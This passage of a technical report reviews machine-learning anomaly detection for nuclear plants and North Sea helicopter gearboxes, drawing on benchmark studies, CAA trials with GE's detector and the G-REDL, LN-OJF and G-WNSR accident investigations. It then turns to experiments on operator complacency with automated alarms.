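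### AI products in US plants in 2026

By October 2026, AI products had spread much further through American plants than these experiments suggest, though most of them searched documents and did not monitor equipment. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI during the year and that most had accepted.

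The most widely available product is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which Atomic Canyon (2026) opened to the North American fleet in August after a six-month pilot. Staff can ask it questions in ordinary language and get answers with citations to the source records. They can also search for earlier events at other plants, even if the reports use different words from the query. A function to guide users through troubleshooting was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year.

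Searching reports of past events could improve safety. The lesson of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, for example, never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A search tool makes such reports easier to find, but someone still has to think to search. Its citations also give users something to check, which many diagnostic models don't.

Also drawing on the IEEE Spectrum report, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026) that Atomic Canyon used 53 million pages of public NRC documents to teach its model the industry's vocabulary and rules. Trey Lauderdale, the company's chief executive, expects that plants will still need people to run them for the foreseeable future, because the decisions are high-risk and strictly regulated.

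Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI in July to help plant teams diagnose equipment problems and manage alarms. It combines sensor data with work orders, operator logs, condition reports, procedures and design documents. For example, an engineer who gets a high-temperature alert could see that technicians replaced the sensor last month or that the same pump had a similar problem years ago.

Combining sensor monitoring with written records is sensible because the records can contain evidence that doesn't come from the sensor in question, and engineers often have to search several systems to find it. Software that shows an old work order next to the sensor trend lets the engineer use the record as an independent check. If the software merges them into one fluent explanation, the engineer may be less likely to notice a misread record than if they had read the original file.

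Nuclearn says that Equipment AI is in use at several plants and has significantly sped up alarm response and diagnosis. The company gives no figures, does not name the plants and does not say how often the diagnoses are wrong. Faster response alone is also a doubtful measure, since an engineer can clear an alarm quickly by accepting a wrong explanation. These benefits remain the vendor's claims until a plant or an outside researcher publishes results.

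In August, Nuclearn (2026) announced a collaboration with GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators for nuclear operators. Nuclearn plans to use simulator access and data to develop decision support for operators and tools that detect early signs of drift in equipment or procedures. Simulators are attractive for this purpose because they can reproduce accidents that almost never happen in real plants, but they can also make a detector look much better than it is.

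### From the simulator to a real plant

The best evidence on pattern-recognition monitoring comes from chemical plants. For three decades, researchers have tested anomaly detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023) compared modern methods on it and recommended those that reconstruct their input, such as autoencoders.

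A test on real equipment contradicted that recommendation. *Benchmarking Deep Anomaly Detection on Real Process Data* (Muraleedharan, Hartung and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 of the methods on data from a small distillation plant in Germany with 17 sensors. The plant processed only water, which should have made the task fairly easy. The researchers scored the methods with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of anomalies detected and equals 1 only when both are perfect. The best method scored 0.91, but 15 of the 22 scored less than 0.3.

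The rankings changed as well:

| Method | Rank on the simulator | Rank on the real plant |
|---|---|---|
| MTAD_GAT | 21 | 1 |
| THOC | 22 | 3 |
| BEATGAN | 1 | 10 |
| TCN_AE | 2 | 21 |

The method that ranked second-best on the simulator ranked second-worst on the plant, so simulator results alone could mislead a buyer. Some of the low scores may be due to the small training set of five runs, each about 1,000 time steps long. Muraleedharan and colleagues thought more data would help, but a new monitoring system at a real plant may also have little suitable data.

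A later, larger study, *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026), tested 30 methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, on two pilot-scale distillation processes with real chemical mixtures. Average scores were again far below those usually reported for the simulator. No method was consistently the best, and the ranking depended on the process and the performance measure. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes a similar experience at a batch plant, where preliminary tests gave "only very poor results".

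F1's weakness for a control room or monitoring centre is that it doesn't fix the number of false alarms staff have to handle. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, a preprint from Argonne, Blakely (2026) set the allowed false-alarm rate at 0.1% before comparing 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on data from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. At one decision every 30 seconds, that rate gives about three false alarms a day.

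Seven disturbances were common to both. For each one, Blakely reports the best detection rate within each family of detectors:

| Family | Simulator | Sodium loop |
|---|---|---|
| Classical statistical methods | 1.00 for six of seven disturbances | 1.00 for five of seven |
| Neural networks | From 0 to 1.00, with three at 0.79 or more | From 0 to 0.12 |

The neural networks lost most of their ability to detect the disturbances. Their detection rate fell from 0.90 to 0.01 for one disturbance and from 1.00 to 0.10 for another. The classical methods did much better, although their detection rate for one disturbance fell from 1.00 to 0.06. Both types of method missed one other disturbance on both systems.

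These detection rates are shares of disturbed readings, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that a disturbance would go unnoticed. Suppose a disturbance happens once a month and lasts an hour, or 120 readings. At a detection rate of 0.90, the software flags 108 of them, a cluster that an analyst could hardly overlook. At a rate of 0.01, it flags about one, which the analyst would have no reason to pick out from the month's 86 or so false alarms.

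Blakely's comparison cannot show that simulation caused the drop, because a chemical process and a sodium loop differ in many other ways. Both systems also ran almost entirely at steady state. Blakely expects neural networks to do relatively better in a plant that often starts up, shuts down or changes load, where simple statistical models fit poorly, but Blakely had no data to test this.

None of these studies used an operating nuclear plant, and none directly evaluates the kernel regression that utilities use. Utilities can also build their libraries of normal states from their own equipment, which gives them an advantage over the researchers who started from a simulator. The results are more relevant to the Halden alarm filter and to any product whose evidence comes mainly from simulated accidents. They also complicate the trade-off that Walker and colleagues describe, in which the most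 accurate methods are the hardest to explain, because on the sodium loop the statistical methods were usually both easier to explain and better at detection.

Before relying on a detector, a plant can run it on several years of the plant's own records, at a false-alarm rate its analysts could handle, and count how many known faults it would have caught. But a well-run plant has few faults to count. *NoBOOM* (2025) is a public collection of chemical-plant data that includes a working process at the German company BASF. It was meant to ease the same shortage in the chemical industry, where companies usually keep such records private. Nuclear utilities could similarly pool their fault records, including faults their software missed.

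## Vibration monitoring in North Sea helicopters

A helicopter's main rotor gearbox has no backup. If a gear breaks, the rotor can come off, so engineers have to find damage while it is still small. They do this partly with a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), which measures vibration in flight and gives an engineer numbers and alerts after landing. Operators fitted the first of these systems to North Sea helicopters in the early 1990s. The public record of the faults they caught and missed is much fuller than the record for equipment monitoring in nuclear plants.

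The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) made vibration monitoring compulsory in June 1999 for UK-registered passenger helicopters with more than nine passenger seats. It credits health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) with a significant part of the fall in accidents caused by mechanical failure. But it found that the usual way of setting alarm thresholds missed some faults, and it spent more than a decade testing whether machine learning could do better. The main account of that work is the CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012).

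### From accelerometer to maintenance decision

Jarvis and Sleight (2011) investigated the crash of the helicopter G-REDL for the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). Their *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* describes the helicopter's HUMS, which had 18 accelerometers (vibration sensors) on the engines, gearboxes and airframe.

A raw vibration recording is too noisy to use directly. For a shaft or gear, the software lines up successive rotations and averages them. Vibration that repeats at every turn remains, while the rest tends to cancel out. Averaging 100 rotations cuts random noise to about a tenth. Bearing faults are harder to detect because bearing vibration doesn't repeat with each turn of the shaft, so this averaging doesn't work.

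The software then computes condition indicators, each a single number meant to track one kind of damage. One measures vibration that occurs once per rotation, which rises if a shaft is out of balance. Another measures vibration that occurs each time gear teeth meet. A third measures how impulsive the signal is, since a damaged tooth can produce a sharp knock on each turn.

The system on G-REDL calculated most indicators only in steady cruise, so that engineers could compare flights. It worked through the components in turn, and a full sweep took about 30 minutes. It wrote the results to a memory card that held about 10 hours of data. Staff loaded the card into a ground computer after landing, usually once a day, and an engineer then had to acknowledge each flight and any alerts on that computer.

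Of the two alert levels, red required immediate investigation of the component, and amber required the engineer to check related indicators and watch the trend. But only about 19% of the indicators had a threshold, and none of the bearing indicators did. An engineer would notice a change in the others only by looking at the graphs.

Some systems set alert thresholds from the whole fleet's data, and others learn a threshold for each component from its first readings after installation. A learned threshold is more sensitive because gearboxes of the same type vibrate differently. But if mechanics assemble a gearbox badly, the system treats the resulting vibration as normal. Similarly, engineers normally reset the baseline in Bristow Helicopters' HUMS after investigating an alert, so a reading could remain abnormal for the fleet without triggering another alert.

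An engineer who isn't sure about an alert can put the gearbox on "close monitoring" and let the helicopter keep flying, or ask the manufacturer. For G-REDL's type of helicopter, the operator was supposed to send the manufacturer, Eurocopter, a form describing the problem, the warnings and the flight conditions. Eurocopter had no direct link to the operator's data and relied on emailed screenshots and occasional copies of the database.

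Besides vibration data, the engineer has evidence from magnetic chip detectors in the gearbox oil, which catch metal particles from worn parts. Mechanics remove and inspect the detectors at fixed intervals.

### The CAA's first studies

By the 1990s, a HUMS typically produced more than a megabyte of data per flight, and the CAA doubted that people could examine it all properly. It commissioned two studies, and *Intelligent Management of Helicopter HUMS Data* (Azzam and Harrison, 1999) reports both.

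The first study, which began in 1993, tried clustering on oil samples. Clustering is a form of unsupervised learning that groups similar samples without labels showing which came from faulty gearboxes. The analysis used the concentrations of iron, silver, aluminium and magnesium, and picked out two unusual gearboxes. One had spalling, or surface flaking, on a mast bearing. Nobody had reported anything wrong with the other. After the researchers refined the data processing, two more gearboxes stood out, and a strip-down report confirmed spalling in one.

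The researchers also tried supervised learning, in which the software learns from labelled examples. They reported that it recognised every sample from normal bearings and from a spalled epicyclic bearing, and 75% of samples from a spalled mast bearing. The method could have detected the mast-bearing fault 170 flying hours before the chip detector did. However, the data included only eight samples related to that fault, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on another gearbox.

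A test on rotor vibration was closer to daily use. The researchers developed their method on 5,585 downloads from 23 Super Pumas and tested it on a later set of downloads. It raised an alarm about one helicopter, which turned out to be in heavy maintenance, and flagged another as questionable, whose data-processing unit had been replaced. It did not flag a third helicopter that worried the line engineer, because valid data were missing for some of the flight conditions the method needed.

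The second study used data from two gearbox tests in which engineers had deliberately introduced defects. The CAA concluded from the two studies that unsupervised learning was the more promising approach, because healthy data are plentiful and examples of every possible failure will probably never exist. The CAA wanted operators, at least at first, to use the software only alongside existing analysis, to show analysts which data to examine.

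A near miss in 2002 made the work more urgent. After a chip warning, mechanics removed a Super Puma's main gearbox and found a large crack in the bevel pinion, a gear that turns the drive through an angle. This kind of crack normally releases no debris, but a secondary crack had happened to shed a fragment. Although several vibration indicators had been changing, none had triggered a HUMS alert.

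### How GE's anomaly detector works

The CAA hired GE Aviation to build a detector that would have detected the pinion fault, and GE worked on it with Bristow from 2004 to 2009. GE's model scores how common a whole combination of indicators is among healthy gearboxes, whereas kernel regression, described in the previous section, estimates what each sensor should read.

The model is a Gaussian mixture, which describes healthy data as several overlapping bell curves, or clusters. For a set of indicators x, the density is:

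p(x) = w₁N(x; m₁, S₁) + w₂N(x; m₂, S₂) + … + wₖN(x; mₖ, Sₖ)

Each N is a bell curve in several dimensions, with centre m and spread S, and the weights w add up to 1. A low density means few healthy gearboxes have produced such readings.

One bell curve isn't enough when healthy gearboxes fall into distinct groups. Suppose half of them read about 10 on some indicator and half about 20, each group with a standard deviation of 1. A single curve fitted to all of them has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. With limits at three standard deviations, neither a reading of 15 nor one of 28 would set off an alert, although 15 is the fitted mean and lies five of the groups' own standard deviations from either group. A mixture with two clusters gives both readings a very low density.

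The mixture model would still classify a gearbox as normal if its reading moved from 10 to 20, because both values are common in the fleet. GE therefore built "absolute" models, which use the readings themselves, and "trend" models, which use how far each reading has moved from that gearbox's own running median.

The historical data included undetected faults and readings from bad sensors, which the model could learn as normal. To reduce this risk, GE started with more clusters than the model needed, scored each one by how well it represented gearboxes in general, and removed the least representative. An engineer sets the approximate share of the data to treat as suspect. This would usually be 1 or 2%, but GE used 8% for Bristow's data because so many instruments had been faulty.

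The output is a fitness score, which falls as the readings become less normal. In the first trial, the software raised an alert if three of the last four scores were beyond the threshold. For the second trial, GE converted the score to a "probability of anomaly" between 0 and 1, so that one threshold of 0.9 could apply to every component. This value measures how extreme the readings are, not the chance of a fault, which also depends on how common faults are.

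GE also added "influence factors", which showed how much each indicator contributed to an alert. Like SHAP and LIME, they gave the engineer a starting point but no independent evidence.

On the recorded data from the cracked pinion, the trend model's output became clearly abnormal about 40 flying hours before the gearbox was removed from the helicopter. No single indicator had stood out from the rest of the fleet, so combining them made a real difference. But the developers knew about this crack from the start, and catching it was their key test, so helicopters in service provide better evidence.

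### Two trials with Bristow

Bristow's European fleet had 15 AS332L Super Pumas at the start of the programme. Every night, computers in Aberdeen sent the day's HUMS data to GE in Southampton, and Bristow's engineers could view the results through a website. The first trial ran from May to November 2006. The second began in January 2008 and continued informally until December. CAA compares the number of alerts with those from Bristow's existing HUMS:

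| | First trial (June to November 2006) | Second trial (January to December 2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Existing HUMS alerts | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Anomaly-detector alerts | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| Detector alerts per 100 flying hours | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| The same with a threshold of 0.98 | – | 5.3 |

In the first trial, the detector produced about eight alerts a day, no fewer than the old system. Most alerts in that trial came from a few aircraft with persistent problems. A bad sensor could keep the detector in alert for weeks. The comparison in the second trial is a little unfair to the old system because it uses raw counts, and the old system's software could by then filter out some alerts.

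Raising the threshold to 0.98 would have cut the second trial's alerts by more than 60%, to fewer than two a day. GE tested the higher threshold on 15 selected cases, and 14 would still have triggered alerts. The exception was an oil-cooler problem that followed maintenance. This is a good result, but it covers only cases that somebody had already noticed.

Each trial report described 15 such cases, and the second included three from 2007. One case in each set counts under two headings:

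| Outcome | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Detector found a fault that the HUMS missed | 6 | 1 |
| Both found it | 4 | 9 |
| HUMS found a fault that the detector missed | 1 | 0 |
| HUMS alert was false or premature | 1 | 1 (possibly) |
| Detector alert was false or premature | 2 | 1 |
| Cause unknown | 2 | 4 |

Five of the six faults that only the detector found in the first set were in the HUMS itself, such as bad sensors and wiring. They still mattered, because a helicopter with a bad sensor flies without part of its monitoring. In one case, engineers moved a data-processing unit to another helicopter and the alerts then appeared there, which confirmed that the unit was faulty.

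The sixth involved a main gearbox that triggered alerts for months before Bristow removed it because of metal in the oil. Nobody established whether the alerts and the metal had the same cause. Bristow asked Eurocopter for strip-down reports on this gearbox and every other one it rejected during the two trials, but received none. The researchers therefore counted a fault as correctly detected if the operator decided maintenance was necessary, or if the readings returned to normal afterwards.

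Readings that return to normal after a gearbox is replaced are weak evidence of a fault, because replacing a healthy gearbox that vibrates unusually would have the same effect. The paper claims better fault detection and fewer false alerts. Its cases support the narrower claim that the detector found unusual data earlier and more clearly. They don't show what share of its alerts were true, because almost nobody looked inside the gearboxes.

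The missed fault was damage to tail-rotor hinge bearings, which the old HUMS had caught with a single indicator. Other aircraft had suffered similar bearing damage after a change of grease, so the model may have learned some of the damage as normal. GE also suspected that a change in one of the model's eight indicators could be masked by the other seven. GE built a separate model from shaft indicators alone, which gave clear alerts on the same data. In the second trial, this model agreed with HUMS alerts on two other tail rotors.

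An input shaft stayed in false alert for a long time although every indicator was within the fleet's range, and the influence factors that engineers could see did not explain why. GE's specialists traced the alert to an unusual relationship between two indicators, using another version of the factors that engineers did not normally see. Nobody knew what caused the relationship, and they decided that no action was necessary.

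The detector was one more system for Bristow's engineers to check. In the second trial, GE's analysts took over some of this work by screening the alerts and sending Bristow a daily report, so Bristow's engineers only had to follow up the alerts GE had picked out.

The CAA was satisfied that the detector was effective and practical. By December 2011, AgustaWestland had licensed it for the AW139 helicopter, and Eurocopter was developing its own version.

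### Testing the method on tail rotors

The CAA next asked GE to apply the method to tail rotors, which HUMS monitored less thoroughly than gearboxes. The CAA's *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (2012) uses the known failures of three parts: a blade on a Canadian Forces Bell 412, the part that changes the blades' pitch on the Super Puma 9M-STT, and a hinge retainer on another Super Puma, G-PUMH. GE ranked the aircraft by their lowest fitness scores and by the severity of their trends. It also compared alerts on Bristow's helicopters with their maintenance records.

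Ranking the aircraft is a sensible test when there are so few failures. If the failed aircraft ranks first out of 100, an analyst with time to examine only a few would probably have looked at it. If it ranks thirtieth, the software may have detected something but would not have helped. Even a first-place ranking depends on hindsight, because some aircraft always ranks first, and on an ordinary day it usually has nothing seriously wrong with it.

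### G-REDL: a chip that people misread

On 1 April 2009, the helicopter G-REDL was flying from the Miller oil platform to Aberdeen when its main gearbox broke up and the rotor came off. All 16 people on board died. A fatigue crack had broken one of the eight second-stage planet gears, which circle a central gear in the upper "epicyclic" part of the gearbox.

The HUMS had recorded warnings from the epicyclic chip detector a week earlier. Jarvis and Sleight reconstruct the sequence:

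| Date | Chip warnings | What people saw |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 667 | No alert on the ground computer |
| 25 March, first flights | 76 | An alert, after the helicopter had left again |
| 25 March, second flights | 94 | Another alert, then a particle on the detector |
| 26 to 31 March | 0 | Nothing on repeated inspections |
| 1 April | 4 in the minutes before the gearbox failed | No light in the cockpit |

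The memory card had not closed down properly, possibly because it was full, so the warnings on 24 March went unseen. The ground computer still copied all the data, but it displayed no alerts and printed no health report. An engineer could have found the warnings only by searching the menus. The operator, Bond Offshore Helicopters, had seen the problem before but did not know its full consequences until the investigation.

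The count was also misleading. On 25 March the screen showed "94 CHIP(S) DETECTED", but the system had counted electrical contacts, not chips. It logged a new warning each time the contact broke and then resumed for another 15 seconds. Eurocopter thought a single particle that barely bridged the gap had most likely caused the 667 warnings.

When the helicopter returned on 25 March, the first inspection found nothing on the detectors. After the second download, an engineer checked them again and found one particle, 2.88 by 0.8 millimetres. He did not think it unusual, because mechanics had replaced the rotor head on 1 March and this work sometimes left particles behind. Bond nevertheless began planning to replace the gearbox.

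If a particle was found on this detector, the maintenance manual required engineers to open the epicyclic module and collect any other particles from a ring of magnets below it. Nobody used this procedure. The magnets were meant to protect the lower gearbox from debris, but they also kept debris from reaching the detectors, so one particle on the detector could mean many more on the ring.

The engineers telephoned Eurocopter instead, mainly about a vibration trend in a different gear. Bond's engineer remembered telling the HUMS specialist that the particle was on the epicyclic detector. The specialist understood that the epicyclic detector had given the warning but that mechanics had found a few particles in the bottom of the main gearbox. He said he had remarked that this was odd, but Bond's engineers did not remember the remark. The specialist passed his version on to a gearbox expert,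 and Eurocopter assumed that Bond had already completed the relevant checks.

Eurocopter replied by email that Bond should follow a general procedure for examining particles. If the particles covered less than 50 square millimetres and a check of a nut on the rotor brake found nothing abnormal, the helicopter could fly the next morning. The procedure had no photographs, so the engineers relied on its written descriptions. They decided that the particle was silver or cadmium plating, which the procedure listed as unimportant. They cancelled the gearbox replacement and inspected the detectors more often. The gear failed about 36 flying hours after they found the particle.

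Bond had not used the form for HUMS queries, although it had used it for another helicopter that same day. The form would have put the particle's location in writing, but that might not have been enough, because the engineers also had to know which procedure applied. The vibration trend that prompted the call and occupied the specialists turned out to be an error in the ground software.

### What the vibration data could not show

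G-REDL's vibration data gave no useful warning of the gear failure. No relevant indicator crossed a threshold. Eurocopter's design office calculated extra indicators from the raw data and found two that had risen in the last weeks before the accident, but its specialists said these rises would not have led them to recommend any maintenance. The AAIB then had GE run the detector from the Bristow trials on the data. GE found no anomaly connected with the failed gear or its bearing.

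The system was not working as designed because it used the wrong rotation speeds for one type of bearing analysis in the epicyclic module. This made the indicators from that analysis invalid, so GE's result is not a completely fair test of vibration monitoring. The more basic difficulties were that a planet gear's bearing moves around the gearbox as it turns, and that its faint, high-frequency vibration has to pass through other moving parts to reach a sensor on the outside. The system's training notes warned that a sensor more than one bearing diameter away was less likely to pick up a useful signal.

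Between the accident and August 2010, Eurocopter also reviewed the HUMS data for every case of spalling in the outer ring of a planet-gear bearing on this helicopter type and found no change in vibration in any of them. Mechanics had rejected all of those parts because of metal in the oil.

On the final flight, the first physical sign may have come about three and a half minutes before the first cockpit warning, as a change in the cockpit sound recording too slight to hear. The epicyclic chip detector reacted about 20 seconds later, but on this model it was not connected to a cockpit light. The co-pilot radioed that the helicopter was serviceable seconds before the oil pressure fell.

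### LN-OJF: no usable warning

Seven years later, on 29 April 2016, the rotor came off another Super Puma, the EC225 LN-OJF, as it approached Bergen. All 13 people on board died. Norwegian investigators traced the crash to a fatigue fracture in a second-stage planet gear, the same type of part that had failed on G-REDL.

In their 2018 report, the investigators concluded that the crack had started at a tiny pit in the surface of the bearing's outer ring and then grown beneath the surface towards the gear teeth. It released very little metal, so the EC225's epicyclic chip detector had little debris to react to, even though it had a cockpit warning that G-REDL had lacked. The vibration monitoring gave no usable warning either. The investigators considered it unlikely that the maintenance procedures and monitoring systems in use at the time could have detected the fracture.

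Engineers relied on chip detectors because they expected a damaged planet bearing to shed plenty of metal over a long period before the gear was in danger, as many bearings did. The crack on LN-OJF did not follow that pattern, so chip detection and vibration monitoring both missed it, even though they measured different things. The remedies are mostly changes to the gear's design, service life and inspection.

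### G-WNSR: a warning on the wrong screen

The crew of G-WNSR, a Sikorsky S-92, lost control of the tail rotor while landing on the West Franklin platform on 28 December 2016. The helicopter spun, struck the deck and came to rest near the edge. Nobody was hurt. A bearing on the shaft that changes the pitch of the tail-rotor blades had failed.

In this case, the health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) detected the damage, recording readings above the limit for the bearing on the day before the accident. Staff downloaded the data that evening. The engineer who reviewed it noticed something unusual but did not identify the readings above the limit, and the helicopter flew the next day.

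The AAIB's 2018 report attributed this partly to the limits of human performance and partly to the design of the ground software. The software also had an undocumented fault that could affect how it displayed the data. Engineers did not always view the readings with the method recommended in the manufacturer's guide, but a reading above a safety limit should be visible whichever method they use.

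The case resembles G-REDL's first day of chip warnings. Both times, the system had produced the right result and the data were in the ground computer, but the summary screen did not show them.

### Which failures better algorithms could fix

The causes overlap in G-REDL, which had no useful vibration signal, a day of hidden chip warnings and a particle that people misunderstood. Each problem needs a different remedy:

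| Problem | Case | Would a better algorithm help? |
|---|---|---|
| Signal spread across several indicators | Cracked pinion, 2002 | Yes: GE's model flagged it about 40 hours early |
| No detectable signal | LN-OJF; vibration data on G-REDL | Not with the same sensors |
| Signal misunderstood | Particle on G-REDL | Very little |
| Signal shown badly | G-WNSR; G-REDL on 24 March | Only if the display also improves |

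Missing signals are the hardest limit for machine learning to overcome. GE's detector used condition indicators that the HUMS had already computed, so it could not recover anything they left out. A model trained on raw vibration might do somewhat better, and newer systems monitor planet gears individually. Sensors inside the gearbox or better oil monitoring would add information that a new model cannot. Eurocopter stopped supporting laboratory oil analysis in 1986, arguing that chip detectors were safe enough and that the analysis led to unjustified removals.

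Bond and Eurocopter needed a shared written record of where the particle was found, and photographs of typical debris, to avoid misunderstanding it. Software could have linked the warning to the correct procedure without machine learning, but on 25 March the ground computer directed engineers to a card for a fault in the chip-detection system. Operators did not get a card that led to the right inspection until March 2010.

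An ordinary limit had already detected the fault on G-WNSR, so a more sophisticated detector was not needed there either. The engineer needed software that displayed the exceedance prominently until someone dealt with it. A more sensitive algorithm with the same display could even have made things worse by adding more alerts.

### Ranking the alerts

GE also explored how software might prioritize alerts for engineers. Its last research tasks, finished in 2009, produced demonstrations rather than a working product. The software scored each anomaly by how extreme and how rare it was, because sensor faults were common and real gearbox faults were not. It suppressed repeat alerts unless the readings had changed significantly, and it looked for patterns typical of bad sensors or recent maintenance. It rated the cracked pinion as highly significant.

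A system that ranks alerts by rarity and treats common patterns as harmless could have given low priority to the tail-rotor bearing damage that followed the change of grease, because the fault affected several helicopters. The CAA also warns that giving an operator information that leads to the wrong conclusion can be dangerous. A ranking is safer if the engineer still has to clear every exceedance of a fixed limit, whatever its score.

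### Replacing an inspection

In all these cases HUMS supplemented ordinary maintenance. Regulators use the term "airworthiness credit" when they allow monitoring to replace or change a required task, for example by letting an operator skip an inspection while the vibration readings stay normal. The operator then skips the inspection because the software has raised no alert, so a missed fault is much more serious.

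The FAA's guidance for large helicopters requires the applicant to first consider what would happen if the monitoring failed. More serious consequences require stronger evidence. The evidence must cover the whole chain, from the sensor through the ground computer to the mechanic's instructions. That chain would include G-REDL's memory card and G-WNSR's display, although neither is part of the detection algorithm.

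The applicant also has to show that the method detects the fault in question. The best evidence comes from deliberately damaged parts and from in-service faults confirmed by taking the component apart. The operator then introduces the system under controlled conditions that let it compare the results with existing inspections.

As with the Halden alarm filter, a short run of successes cannot establish a low miss rate. A system that detects 20 faults out of 20 could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that it misses no more than 1%, it would have to detect 299 in a row. No helicopter fleet should ever have that many dangerous gear cracks, so applicants depend on test rigs and an understanding of how the part fails. The Bristow trials could not have supported credit of this kind because they produced no strip-down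 reports.

The warning time also determines how often the data must be reviewed. The 40 hours of warning for the cracked pinion would be enough with daily downloads. The exceedances on G-WNSR came only a day before the accident, so a review every few days would have been useless even with a perfect display. Credit therefore has to apply to a particular component and type of damage. Vibration monitoring might justify fewer inspections of a tail-rotor drive bearing with a sensor beside it, but the G-REDL accident gives no grounds for dropping the chip-detector inspection that protects a planet gear.

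GE presented the ability to update its learned models with new fleet data as an advantage, and for an advisory tool it is. If an inspection depends on a model, however, each update could change which faults the model detects, and the applicant would have to show that the evidence still holds. Even for advisory use, the CAA recommended controls on how operators develop and update the models, and a controlled introduction to service.

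Regulators are still working out what evidence to require for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed rules on learning assurance in November 2025 (described in a later section). For now, the CAA's 1999 advice remains a reasonable guide to using these detectors. They should point the analyst to unusual data, in addition to the existing checks.

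## Experiments on complacency, from laboratory tasks to plant simulators

Investigators could only partly explain why the engineer who reviewed G-WNSR's vibration data overlooked readings above the limit. A single accident has many possible causes, but in an experiment researchers can give many people the same task and change one feature of the automation at a time. Researchers have studied complacency, or checking automation too little, this way for more than 30 years. Much of the evidence comes from students doing simple simulated tasks. The few experiments with professionals in realistic simulators have not clearly shown the same effects, and researchers disagree about why.

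### Missing what the automation misses

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer over four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

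For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine was constant caught substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied.

Trust in reliable automation doesn't fully explain this result, because the constant conditions included automation that was always unreliable. People may settle into a routine of few checks unless a changing error rate gives them a reason to keep looking.

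Participants caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and participants knew what to look for. They missed failures when other tasks competed for their attention.

Suppose, for example, that a failure stays visible for 10 seconds. Someone who looks at the display every 10 seconds will catch every failure, but someone who is busy with fuel and steering and looks every 30 seconds will catch only a third, even though both may understand the display equally well. Looking less often leaves more time for the other tasks, so it can seem sensible until a missed failure has consequences.

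A designer who tests a monitoring display on people with nothing else to do will therefore overestimate how well a busy operator would use it. An analyst in a monitoring centre is closer to the single-task condition than a control-room operator following a procedure, although one with hundreds of signals to watch must also divide attention among them.

### Trusting an alarm and trusting silence

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance with an alarm system as the tendency to act on its alerts, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. An operator can be high in compliance and low in reliance, or the reverse.

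In theory, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of silent checks at which nothing is wrong. Suppose two aids each make 200 checks, 20 of which involve a fault:

| | Sensitive aid | Strict aid |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 0 |
| Correct results overall | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
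| Share of alarms that are true | 67% | 100% |
| Share of silent checks that are correct | 100% | 95% |
| Sensible response to an alarm | Verify it | Act on it |
| Sensible response to silence | Do other work | Keep checking |

A vendor could truthfully describe both aids as 95% reliable, but they require opposite habits from operators. The strict aid's silence also looks more trustworthy than it is, because it is correct 95% of the time even though the aid misses half the faults.

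Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested these habits in a drone simulator in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. One group had no automated monitor and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had monitors that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other prone to misses. Participants also had to complete a mission and watch the ground. The researchers tracked participants' eyes, which measures checking more directly than counting missed failures does, because a person can look at a gauge and still misread it.

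The results were consistent with the distinction between reliance and compliance. In a related pair of drone experiments, false alarms from low-reliability aids were associated with poorer handling of system failures, while misses were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks. The second effect makes sense because people who can't trust an aid to alert them have to watch the gauges themselves, which leaves less attention for the other tasks.

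The two kinds of error have different effects, however. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. After many false alarms, people were slower to trust an alarm and less willing to trust silence. A user of the sensitive aid in the table would gain nothing from extra checks during silence, because the aid never misses a fault.

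In another experiment, the aid's reliability ranged from 55% to 100%, and each type of error affected both responses. False alarms reduced compliance by a relatively large amount and reliance by less, while misses did the reverse. The studies' results match on the main effect of each error and on false alarms also reducing reliance, but differ on whether misses also reduce compliance.

The visibility of errors may explain some of the differences. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites evidence that people's dependence on automation changes with how obvious its mistakes are. In a laboratory, participants can often see both false alerts and misses on the same screen. An engineer at a plant sees the false alerts but few of the misses, and could therefore start to distrust the alerts while still assuming that no alert means no problem, even if the misses are more serious.

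### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Some software only alerts operators to a problem, while other software diagnoses the problem, chooses a response or carries it out. Researchers describe these differences as the degree of automation, which rises when software takes on later stages of a task, such as choosing an action, or does more of the work within a stage.

The main theory is that a higher degree of automation helps more when it works and does more harm when it fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this to taller trees falling harder, so researchers call it the lumberjack effect. The proposed mechanism is loss of situation awareness, meaning that people who do less of the task know less about its current state when they have to take over.

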